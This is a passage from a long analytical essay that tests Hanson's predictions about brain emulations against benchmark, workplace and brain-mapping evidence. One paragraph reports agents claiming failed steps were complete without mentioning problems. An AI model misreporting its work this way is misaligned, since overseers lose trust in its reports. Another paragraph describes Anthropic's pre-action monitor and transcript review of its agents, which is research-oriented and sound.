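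Individual twins did less well in a larger test. For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues surveyed 2,058 Americans in four rounds, asking 500 questions that took each person 2.4 hours on average. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) used those answers, about 128,000 characters per person, to build twins, then put the same new questions to the twins and their humans across 19 studies. The twins were about 75 per cent accurate, but the correlation between their answers and those of their own humans averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation between people (0.2² = 0.04).

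The two figures are compatible because accuracy here depends on how close an answer is to the right one. Suppose a third of nurses answer 2 on a five-point scale, a third answer 3 and a third answer 4. A twin that always answers 3 is wrong by two-thirds of a point on average, out of a range of four points. That makes it 83 per cent accurate, although its answers do not distinguish one nurse from another. In the twin studies, generic characters built from demographic facts were about as accurate as the detailed twins, but the detailed twins captured differences between people better.

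The twins also erred in consistent directions. Their answers varied less than people's, relied on stereotypes, and were too rational. An employer might welcome more rational staff, but a manager who expects patients and colleagues to be equally rational would misjudge them. The low variety favours emulations less than it seems to, because copies of one emulated nurse would vary even less than twins of a thousand different nurses.

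*Synthetic Personalities* treats any digital twin as a lossy copy, because no set of answers captures a whole person. The loss matters little for an ordinary vacancy, but it would matter if a hospital wanted back a particular manager who had twenty years of knowledge about the staff.

### Operating software made for people

Tests of computer use measure much more directly how well AI can use interfaces made for people. *OSWorld* (2024) gave AI models 369 tasks on a real computer with ordinary programs, such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A script checked whether the resulting files and settings were correct. The best model completed about 12 per cent of the tasks, compared with about 72 per cent for people.

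Models have since scored higher than that human figure, although the comparison is approximate because OSWorld's maintainers corrected many of the tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 per cent using only what appears on the screen. The highest score for any kind of system was 90.2 per cent.

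These tasks take a person only about two minutes each, though. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaced them with 108 longer ones that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, use an old reimbursement website, read the right amount off messy receipts, and trace the order through email and bank records. It also has to find an employee detail in an earlier report, respond to a new email that changes the task halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency it can't resolve any other way. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 per cent on OSWorld-Verified but fully completed only 20.6 per cent of the new tasks.

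Scores rose quickly after that. A list of other benchmarks on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page puts Claude Opus 5 at 44.3 per cent. Many later results report only a partial-credit score, which averages the 27 or so checks in each task. Steel.dev, which collects these scores, reports both measures for Fable 5.1 and warns that the run used modified tasks and grading. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November 2026 figures, which are for a revised version of the test.

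| Test | System | Fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (2024) | Best model tested | 12% | – |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, modified | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 83.5% |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% |

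Partial credit makes the systems look more capable than they are, because an expense claim with one wrong figure may pass most of the checks and still be rejected by the finance department. But the share of tasks fully completed also rose sharply, from 20.6 to 44.3 per cent between two generations of one company's models. Speed is no longer an obvious weakness either. Steel.dev reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, on a subset of the tasks and with simulated delays.

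The reasons for failure are more informative than the scores. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents rarely had trouble with clicking, typing or coding. They forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. By mid-2026, agents could already mostly operate interfaces built for humans, and what they still lacked was closer to the behaviour that colleagues expect.

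### Interfaces made for machines

A system that can use interfaces designed for people may still work better with one designed for it. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested this on software repairs. They built an interface for language models, with its own commands for viewing, searching and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo used it to solve 12.5 per cent of the problems in the SWE-bench benchmark. On a smaller set of 300 problems, it solved 18 per cent with this interface and 11 per cent with only an ordinary command line, where users type instructions to the operating system.

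They also changed one feature at a time. The viewer showed 100 lines of a file at once, and showing the whole file instead cut the success rate from 18 to 12.7 per cent. A search tool modelled on those in human text editors, which step through the results one by one, cut it to 12 per cent. That was worse than offering no special search tool (15.7 per cent), because the model tended to look at every result and use up its budget, whereas a human programmer would have glanced at a few and stopped.

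This advantage faded as the models improved. In 2025 members of the same team released a version of about 100 lines of code that gave models only the command line, and it solved 65 per cent of the problems in a checked version of SWE-bench. Much of the fitting that Yang and colleagues had done for GPT-4 was unnecessary for its successors, so in that case the need for fitting fell without anybody working on it directly.

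In 2024, web pages made for people were holding AI back. Programs can instead use an *application programming interface* (API), which lets them exchange requests and data without a screen. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared agents on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. Agents that called APIs did better than agents that browsed. Agents that could do both did best, completing 38.9 per cent of the tasks, over 24 percentage points more than agents that only browsed.

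Two papers go further. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents share what they learn about the undocumented interfaces behind ordinary websites, so that nobody has to wait for a site's owner to publish one. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that developers should redesign software for machines to call, and regards tools like SWE-agent's as a transitional stage. Commercial protocols for connecting agents to software follow a similar idea. Other agents use whatever interfaces are available. The one described in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, uses both the mouse and the command line on OSWorld 2.0, whereas most official entries had only the screen.

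These comparisons suggest that emulations would gain little advantage from being suited to human interfaces. An emulation would find a human screen natural, but models can now use the same screen, and they can bypass it where there is a direct connection, such as an API. Emulations could also call APIs through other software, but their human eyesight and reading habits would then give them no advantage.

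### Whether language models are "artificial code"

Hanson predicted that code written by artificial code would be more modular, worse organised and quicker to rot than human code. How well language models can test this prediction depends on how closely they resemble the artificial code he had in mind. Hanson's *How Does Brain Code Differ?* lists several distinctions that programmers use but evolution never managed to. The last column below applies his list to language models.

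| Feature | Brain | Conventional program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Inseparable | Separate | Separate |
| Learning and doing | Mixed | Separate | Mostly separate |
| Memory and processing | Mixed | Separate | Mostly mixed |
| Finding stored information | By content | By address | Mostly by content |
| Origin | Evolution and learning | Written by people | Training on data |

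Hanson also says that a brain handles a general task step by step, with the whole brain adding up many small contributions in parallel at each step. That is a fair description of a language model writing a sentence, since it produces one word or part of a word at a time and uses much or all of its network for each. In most respects on Hanson's list, language models are closer to brains than to conventional programs. The main exceptions are the features that make them easy to copy and store.

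Language models, however, write conventional code in languages such as Python. Hanson expected such code to be poor because the AI writing it would be less integrated than a brain. If language models are more brain-like than he assumed, his argument gives less reason to expect bad code, and any bad code they write needs another explanation.

### Whether AI-written code rots faster

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to Hanson's question. An agent writes a program to meet a specification, then extends its own program to meet a new one, and so on for three to eight rounds. The 36 problems have 196 rounds in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, and must later add other programming languages and more complicated kinds of search. The agent never sees the tests and starts each round with no memory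 of the last, so the code is its only record of its earlier work.

Orlanski and colleagues measure *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job). Each function gets a mass of

C × √L,

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with more than ten paths. If a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, its mass is 16 × 10 = 160. Ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines have a mass of 20 each, or 200 together. The program's erosion is then 160/360, or 44 per cent.

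Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 per cent of the runs. The average number of highly complicated functions in a program rose from about 4 to about 24. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. The model had replaced a standard tool for reading commands with a hand-written loop that repeated nearly identical code for each of seven options. *Verbosity*, the share of lines that were wasteful or duplicated, rose in about as many runs as erosion did.

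For comparison, the researchers took 473 open-source Python projects and sampled up to 30 changes from the history of each.

| Measure | AI agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The fivefold difference in the last row is between rates of decay for different kinds of work. A round in SlopCodeBench adds a substantial feature, while a change in a human project may correct one line. The human projects also had maintainers who expected to keep working on the code, whereas the agents were instructed only to meet the specification. A human contractor with the same instructions, hidden tests and no memory of earlier work might write similar code.

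Erosion is also not the same as rot, which would make a program harder to extend. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with success in the next round (−0.018) and only a weak one with the cost of that round (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Agents' pass rate for the core requirements fell from 65 to 36 per cent over the rounds, but ugly code does not seem to have been the main cause. Programs also got bigger and the requirements accumulated.

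Better instructions produced cleaner code from the start. With a prompt listing bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds it solved completely also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent. In most cases the code still deteriorated as the rounds went on.

Feedback during the work did much more. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models with a tool that named any function with more than six paths that an agent had just changed. Other runs got a general reminder after each change, without measurements. On SlopCodeBench, GPT-6 Luna finished with an erosion of about 0.70 with the reminder and almost zero with the feedback. Claude Haiku 5.5 had only 0.05 with the reminder, so there was little left to remove. Erosion stayed at or below 0.022 in every round for the models that received the feedback.

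Some of that improvement is cosmetic. In the earlier example, an agent could split the 16-path function into four functions with about five paths each, which would cut erosion from 44 per cent to zero without changing any of the program's decisions. When Chapados and colleagues merged such single-use pieces back together, only 8 to 18 per cent of the difference on SlopCodeBench remained for three of the models. Total branching did fall by 14 to 21 per cent, so the agents had simplified something. The feedback had no clear effect on whether the programs worked, though it may have made them slightly less reliable on SlopCodeBench.

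Longer projects are still hard for current models. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps, such as upgrading an interpreter for the language Lua through successive versions, with at least two hours for each step. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8 per cent of individual steps but completed every step in only 18.5 per cent of its attempts. Across all nine models, 70 per cent of steps that followed a success were passed, compared with 14 per cent of those that followed a failure.

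That pattern could come from rot, from earlier errors that carry forward, or from some projects being harder than others. Starting agents on the same step from a correct solution would separate these causes, but Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work. Deng and colleagues made a similar comparison using 98 milestones from seven real projects. Agents scored above 80 per cent on standalone tasks but at most 38 per cent when they had to build on their own earlier work. Their earlier work does hold them back, but this doesn't show that rot is the cause, because an early mistake would have the same effect even in a well-organised program.

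Evidence from real projects is mixed. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-written files less often than human-written ones, and mostly in small ways. That might mean that the code is stable, that few people use it, or that developers are afraid to change it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code by the same agent, Devin, can appear either to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on the method of counting. In one project, 17 per cent of the lines written by agents under human supervision later changed, compared with 93 per cent of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73 and 1 per cent. Both studies found that people did most of the later maintenance, 83 per cent in one and almost nine in ten in the other. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a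 plan for a longer study, says researchers still know too little about how such code holds up over many releases.

Hanson was right that machine-written code would often be less well organised, at least when nobody asks for better. The duplication also fits his account, since he expected fast writers with plenty of memory to add new code freely. But he expected the result to be more modular, whereas agents in these tests kept adding branches to functions that were already overloaded. It remains unproven that machine-written code rots faster in his sense. A short report after each edit also changed the structure of the code greatly, which suggests that the poor organisation comes more from what developers ask of the models than from any lasting difference between machine and human authors.

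### Long working relationships and institutions

Even the longest of these experiments on behaviour cover only a small part of a working life. Park and colleagues went back to their participants after two weeks. A task in OSWorld 2.0 is about a morning's work, and the user the agent can question is simulated, with a fixed set of answers. SlopCodeBench erases the agent's memory between rounds, so the agent has to relearn its own project each time. None of them measures what a ward gains when its manager and deputy have worked together for five years and each knows what the other will overlook.

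Zeng and colleagues provide a little evidence about trust. In 52 per cent of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. When Claude Opus 5.5 gave such a report, the step had failed 26 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for Grok 4.7. People can learn how far to discount a model's reports, as they do with an overconfident colleague. But they would have to learn this again whenever the supplier changed the model, and Anthropic's page lists three versions of Fable alone. An emulation could stay recognisably the same person for decades. Employers could get some of that stability from designed AI by keeping an old version, but they would miss the improvements.

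In a direct test, researchers would give teams an AI colleague for six months, then replace it in half of the teams with an identical copy that had no memory of them. Any drop in those teams' work would measure the value of the relationship. Researchers could run the same test with human staff, moving some to similar teams elsewhere, to see whether people build up more of this value than AI does. If they do, an emulation of an experienced worker would start with an advantage that general training cannot supply.

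None of these experiments tests institutional fit. A perfect score on all of them would not entitle an AI to sign for a controlled drug. Benchmark designers want to measure ability, so they grant permissions in advance. The agent that files an expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 already has the logins and the authority to use them, and no finance director has to decide whether to accept its declaration that the receipts are genuine.

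## How deployed AI and workplaces are adapting to each other

Firms have to decide which tasks and permissions to give an AI. Payroll records, software downloads and robot sales give some idea of their decisions so far, including which tasks they give to designed AI and how much they reorganise around it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Hanson expects automation to take over narrow tasks before broad, tangled ones. Junior staff usually do more of the narrow tasks, so if he is right, AI should reduce demand for them before it affects their managers.

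Something like this may be happening in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a study first released in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. It ranks occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, using ratings made with GPT-4, and divides them into five groups.

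Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by about 6 per cent.

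The first version of the study gave a relative decline of 13 per cent, but it used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. By the current measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has widened by 4 points in a year.

Changes in employment also differ with how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to Claude or work through them with it. Using this data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over. They found no such decline where users mainly collaborate with AI, and workers in their forties in those occupations did slightly better than otherwise expected.

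The researchers also scored occupations on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and mentoring. Their index includes coaching others and resolving conflicts, which is one of Hanson's examples of tangled work. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that need more of this knowledge, even after the researchers allowed for education. A ward manager's sense of when to press a grieving family would count as tacit knowledge, so this part of the study is the closest to behavioural fit.

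The age pattern may instead reflect how firms reduce staff. Nearly all of the gap comes from reduced hiring, with no sign of extra departures. Firms that want fewer staff usually find it easier to stop recruiting than to dismiss people, and that hurts the young most, whatever tasks they do. The researchers reply that the gap also appears in jobs that need no degree, where young people's dependence on new hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed work.

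The size of the effect is uncertain too. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed groups from about 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and 13 points of their 30-point relative fall since mid-2020 reversed that boom. In a national survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data for the same period.

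*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises further evidence against attributing most of the decline to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines among young workers in Denmark, but these had little connection with whether a worker's own firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were the main cause, firms that used it should show larger declines than firms that did not, unless the others were cutting back in anticipation. The payroll evidence is therefore consistent with Hanson's order of automation, but only weakly supports tangling as the reason for that order.

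### AI-written code and AI-led research

Anthropic offers a closer view of one workplace, where designed AI is available early, at cost, to people who know how to use it.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 90% (September 2026) |
| Code contributed per engineer per day | 2024 average | More than 45 times as much (July–September 2026) |
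| AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| Research and development done with full autonomy | – | None in any measured area |

The first two figures come from the company's internal records and appear in its filing for a stock market listing. As Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out, the filing does not define a "contribution", which might be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not report how much of the code people later altered. A count of code also cannot show who decided what to build.

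According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based its estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI R&D work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find the problem, work out what to do, test a solution and deploy it by itself. Anthropic had its own models rate its work using internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks.

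Claude writes nine-tenths of the code and leads about a quarter of the research. Hanson would expect roughly this difference, since writing code to a specification is narrower than running a research project. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division among the company's customers. In about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject.

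More code does not mean proportionally more research, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, pointed out about an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in merged code. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and then takes none, the researcher can finish at most twice as many projects of the same kind, and will spend all their working time on the other half of the job. Kwa still concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. In a firm like this, the tasks that people keep become the bottleneck, so the firm has a strong reason to automate those next.

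Deployed AI seems to be making progress towards the work given to experienced employees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees progress with experience from fixing a specified fault, to investigating why a network is slow, to deciding what a team should build next quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an internal test of the more senior work, which compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026.

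METR also examined Anthropic from outside, with about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI's own help. METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised a further conclusion, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

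People therefore still do much of the broad work, even here. But METR's distinction between well-specified and messy tasks suggests a different reason from Hanson's. Developers can train AI intensively on any task that a computer can grade, and broad tasks are often hard to grade. The two explanations predict different results for tasks that are tangled but easy to check. Claude completed one such task in 11 days when it moved the Bun project to a new programming language. This is only one case, but it suggests that tangling is less of an obstacle than the lack of a good test.

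People may also keep some work because their employer wants them to. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports an amended filing in which Anthropic wrote that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in charge. If it makes those changes, people will continue to lead its research whether or not they are better at the job than AI. The company's total staff has also grown, from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, though its revenue grew far faster.

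### Software, payments and documents rebuilt for AI

Firms have begun to change their software to suit designed AI. The clearest case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 as a standard for connecting AI to software. The owner of a calendar, database or shop runs a small program called a server, which lists the actions it offers. Any AI application that follows the standard can then use them.

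Suppose 20 AI applications need to work with 500 pieces of software. If each pair needs its own connector, developers have to write 20 × 500 = 10,000 of them. With a common standard, they need one for each application and one for each piece of software, or 520 in total, which is about 95 per cent fewer. A new AI application can then enter the market with one connector instead of 500.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all adopted the standard in 2025. When Anthropic handed the standard to a new foundation that December, the company counted more than 10,000 active public servers and 97 million downloads a month of the main software kits. Downloads greatly overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly. The server count is a better sign of refitting, since somebody had to build each server, although many may see little use.

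Some documents are also now written for AI. By the end of 2025, more than 60,000 open-source projects had a file called AGENTS.md, which tells coding agents how to build and test the software. According to Anthropic's study of coding sessions, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity more than doubled from late 2025. In 2024 the programmer Jeremy Howard proposed a similar file for websites, called llms.txt, with a plain summary for language models, but it has done less well. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, checked about 300,000 domains in 2025 and found the file on roughly one in ten, with no sign that it made AI systems cite a site more often.

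These changes look like the start of what the order-of-arrival objection describes, an economy adapting to designed AI before any emulation exists, but much of what developers have written for AI is in ordinary English. An MCP server describes each of its actions in a sentence or two, and an AGENTS.md file reads like a note to a new colleague. An emulated programmer could follow both. Language models have given people a reason to write down things that a human newcomer would also want to know, so this part of the adaptation does little to disadvantage emulations.

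Payment systems have had to change in a different way, because they treat the person at the checkout as the one who decides to buy. Banks also look for automated purchases as a sign of fraud. In September 2025 Google announced a protocol for payments by AI agents, with more than 60 partner organisations. The customer signs a digital "mandate" stating what an agent may buy and on what terms, and the shop and the bank can check the purchase against it. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released their own protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT the same month.

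Announcements like these are easier to find than evidence that agents are buying much. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reported in December 2025 that its x402 protocol, which lets programs pay one another for data and services, had handled more than 100 million payments. Many of the payments in that autumn's surge came from people buying a speculative token, so the total is a poor measure of how much agents were spending.

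The mandates fit AI agents into existing institutions by tying each purchase to a human who remains answerable for it, without giving the agent any standing of its own. An emulation that the law did not recognise as a person would need the same kind of mandate, and could probably use the one designed for AI.

Anthropic also supervises its AI agents in a way that would make no sense for human staff. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and a monitoring system checked every action before it took effect. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, and that a second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and sent about 50 urgent cases a week to people. No hospital could check each of a ward manager's actions in advance. Emulations might also benefit from such supervision if their owners could read their intentions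 as easily as a language model's commands, but nobody has designed it with emulations in mind.

### Agents and robots made for human settings

Deployed AI also adapts to people's schedules. Anthropic (2026) found in its June report on Claude's use that personal conversations rose from about 35 per cent of the total on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends, and that tax questions surged before the American filing deadline. Claude could do office work at any hour, but it mostly does it when people are at their desks to ask for it and use the results.

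How closely AI follows human habits depends on how people access it. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that 52 per cent of work use on Claude's website was collaborative, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that when companies connected their own software to Claude, 77 per cent of use was automated, often with the whole task handed over. Companies probably choose direct connections for tasks that already suit automation, so the connection may not cause the difference. But the difference suggests that human-like conversation matters more when a person is taking part than when software calls software.

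Agents that operate screens go furthest in adapting to human tools, since a website's owner need not change anything, but the owner may still object. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser, Comet, could shop on a customer's behalf. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself and looked like an ordinary person using Google's Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's permissions. Comet's interface fit, which let it buy things on a page made for people, was part of what Amazon objected to. An emulation shopping for its employer could face the same objection.

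Makers of humanoid robots apply an argument much like Hanson's to bodies. They say that stairs, door handles and shelves suit the human frame, so a robot with arms and legs can work in existing buildings without costly alterations. So far, buyers have mostly chosen robots with other shapes. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, about 40 times as many, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of those are arms fixed to the floor or a frame, in spaces engineers laid out for them. Amazon had deployed a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025, many of them low machines that carry shelves to workers across floors that people mostly stay off.

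Humanoid robots have done some useful work. At BMW's factory in South Carolina, a robot made by Figure loaded sheet-metal parts for welding over about 11 months and helped to build more than 30,000 cars. Digit, a robot from Agility Robotics, had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia by November 2025. But each robot did one repetitive task, the kind of work that a purpose-built machine can often do faster. A human shape should help most when a worker does many different tasks in a place that nobody can rearrange.

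A family home is such a place, yet the typical household robot is a disc that vacuums the floor. It doesn't need a human shape because its makers chose a single task that a disc can do in an ordinary house. Designed AI can enter an organisation the same way, by doing only the one job that fits. Humanoids are a much newer product than factory arms, and they may sell far better as they become cheaper and more capable. The present figures show only that customers have often preferred to rebuild a space or narrow a task when the general-purpose alternative was expensive and unproven.

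### How quickly businesses are changing

Official surveys show that firms' use of AI is growing fast from a low base. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about their recent use of AI. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten employees, and Britain's Office for National Statistics regularly surveys business conditions.

| Survey | Earlier share using AI | Later share using AI |
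|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | 3.7% (September 2023) | About 18% (end of 2025, broader question) |
| Eurostat | 8% (2023) | 20% (2025) |
| Office for National Statistics | 9% (September 2023) | 23% (September 2025) |

The American figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10 per cent said yes. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share rose to nearly 18 per cent within weeks. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements might have answered no to the first question and yes to the second.

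In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 55 per cent of large firms used AI, compared with 17 per cent of small ones. The gap could arise because part of the cost of fitting AI to a workplace is the same for firms of any size. But large firms also have more specialists and data, and are more likely to have at least one department that has tried AI.

Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. According to research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, close to half of American workers use it. A worker can draft emails with a chatbot without a new contract, a new chain of command or approval for a new process. This kind of use spreads quickly because the organisation doesn't have to change, but it probably brings smaller gains for the same reason, as when factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the rest of the factory the same.

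Studies of deeper workplace change find that it can hurt businesses at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by McElheran and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, so it mostly covers older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect products or predict breakdowns. Adopters lost productivity and profit in the short run, but earlier adopters that survived grew more strongly later. The losses were concentrated in older businesses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from abandoning established management practices, such as tracking production targets.

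That last finding gives some idea of how much fit can be worth. The old practices had presumably helped people coordinate, and performance suffered when the plants dropped them for a new technology. The finding is also evidence against assuming that established practices will last, since these plants gave theirs up even though it cost them money.

New firms have fewer established ways of working to abandon. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Kim, Kim and Koning ran an experiment with 515 start-ups, all of which could use AI. They showed a randomly chosen half how other firms had reorganised their work around it. Those start-ups found 44 per cent more uses for AI, and their revenue was about 1.9 times that of the comparison group. Both groups had the same technology, so much of the benefit came from knowing where in the business to use it. Much of the difficulty of fitting designed AI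 into workplaces may therefore lie in discovering what to change, which becomes easier for everybody as examples spread. The results may not carry over to hospitals or government offices, where managers cannot redesign processes as quickly.

### Why adoption is hard to interpret

Suppose four hospital groups decline to use an AI ward manager. In the first, families dislike its manner. The second would use it, but the law requires a registered nurse to take charge of controlled drugs. In the third, it forgets instructions during long shifts, and in the fourth, the software costs more than a human manager's salary. A survey would record all four groups as non-users, but only the first two have a problem of fit, which is behavioural in the first and institutional in the second.

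When the Census Bureau asked firms why they did not use AI, the most common answer was that it did not apply to their business. This helps only a little, because the answer could come from a roofing company, whose work is mostly physical, or an accountancy firm whose owner has not looked into AI. AI's capability is hard to separate from its fit with the workplace, even in AI companies' own data. Anthropic has found that Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer, but longer tasks also involve more colleagues, unwritten rules and approvals.

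Better evidence would come from cases where only one factor changed. If a state allowed AI to sign for controlled drugs and its hospitals started using AI ward managers within a year, the law had been the obstacle. If use jumped when a supplier halved its prices, cost had mattered. A new model that followed instructions better, at the same price and under the same rules, would test whether capability had been the obstacle. In practice, models, prices and rules have all been changing within months of one another. Even knowing how capable AI will be would leave much of its economic effect uncertain. When Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI researchers and forecasters about the long-run economy, they disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to it, and much less about how soon such AI would arrive.

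Hanson's claim faces a further difficulty that more data of this kind cannot remove. He compares emulations with designed AI, but nobody has deployed an emulation, so every study of real workplaces compares designed AI with people. People have legal standing and bodies, and most of those in the studies already had the job. People may have kept an occupation because a human mind is worth paying for there, in which case an emulation might do well. They may equally have kept it because the law reserves it for persons, or because it involves physical work such as inserting cannulas, and then an emulation would be shut out like any other software. Where designed AI has already taken over the work, an emulation would have to compete with the AI's price, which may be far below the salary of the person the AI replaced.

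## What emulations would cost and when they might arrive

Nobody has built a human emulation, so any price or arrival date is an estimate. These estimates start from what researchers have already mapped and simulated. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed that work up to September 2025 and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

### Brain maps and simulations so far

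| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten animals | About half the neurons | Crawl and respond to simple cues |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming movements |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, in adults of both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons | Predict responses in feeding and grooming circuits |
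| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons | Run pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

The worm is the most sobering case, because researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet the best models still reproduce only a little of its behaviour, such as zigzag crawling. One reason is that the diagram leaves out a lot. When Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured signals between 23,433 pairs of them, the signals often didn't follow the routes the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict brain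 activity for up to about 20 seconds.

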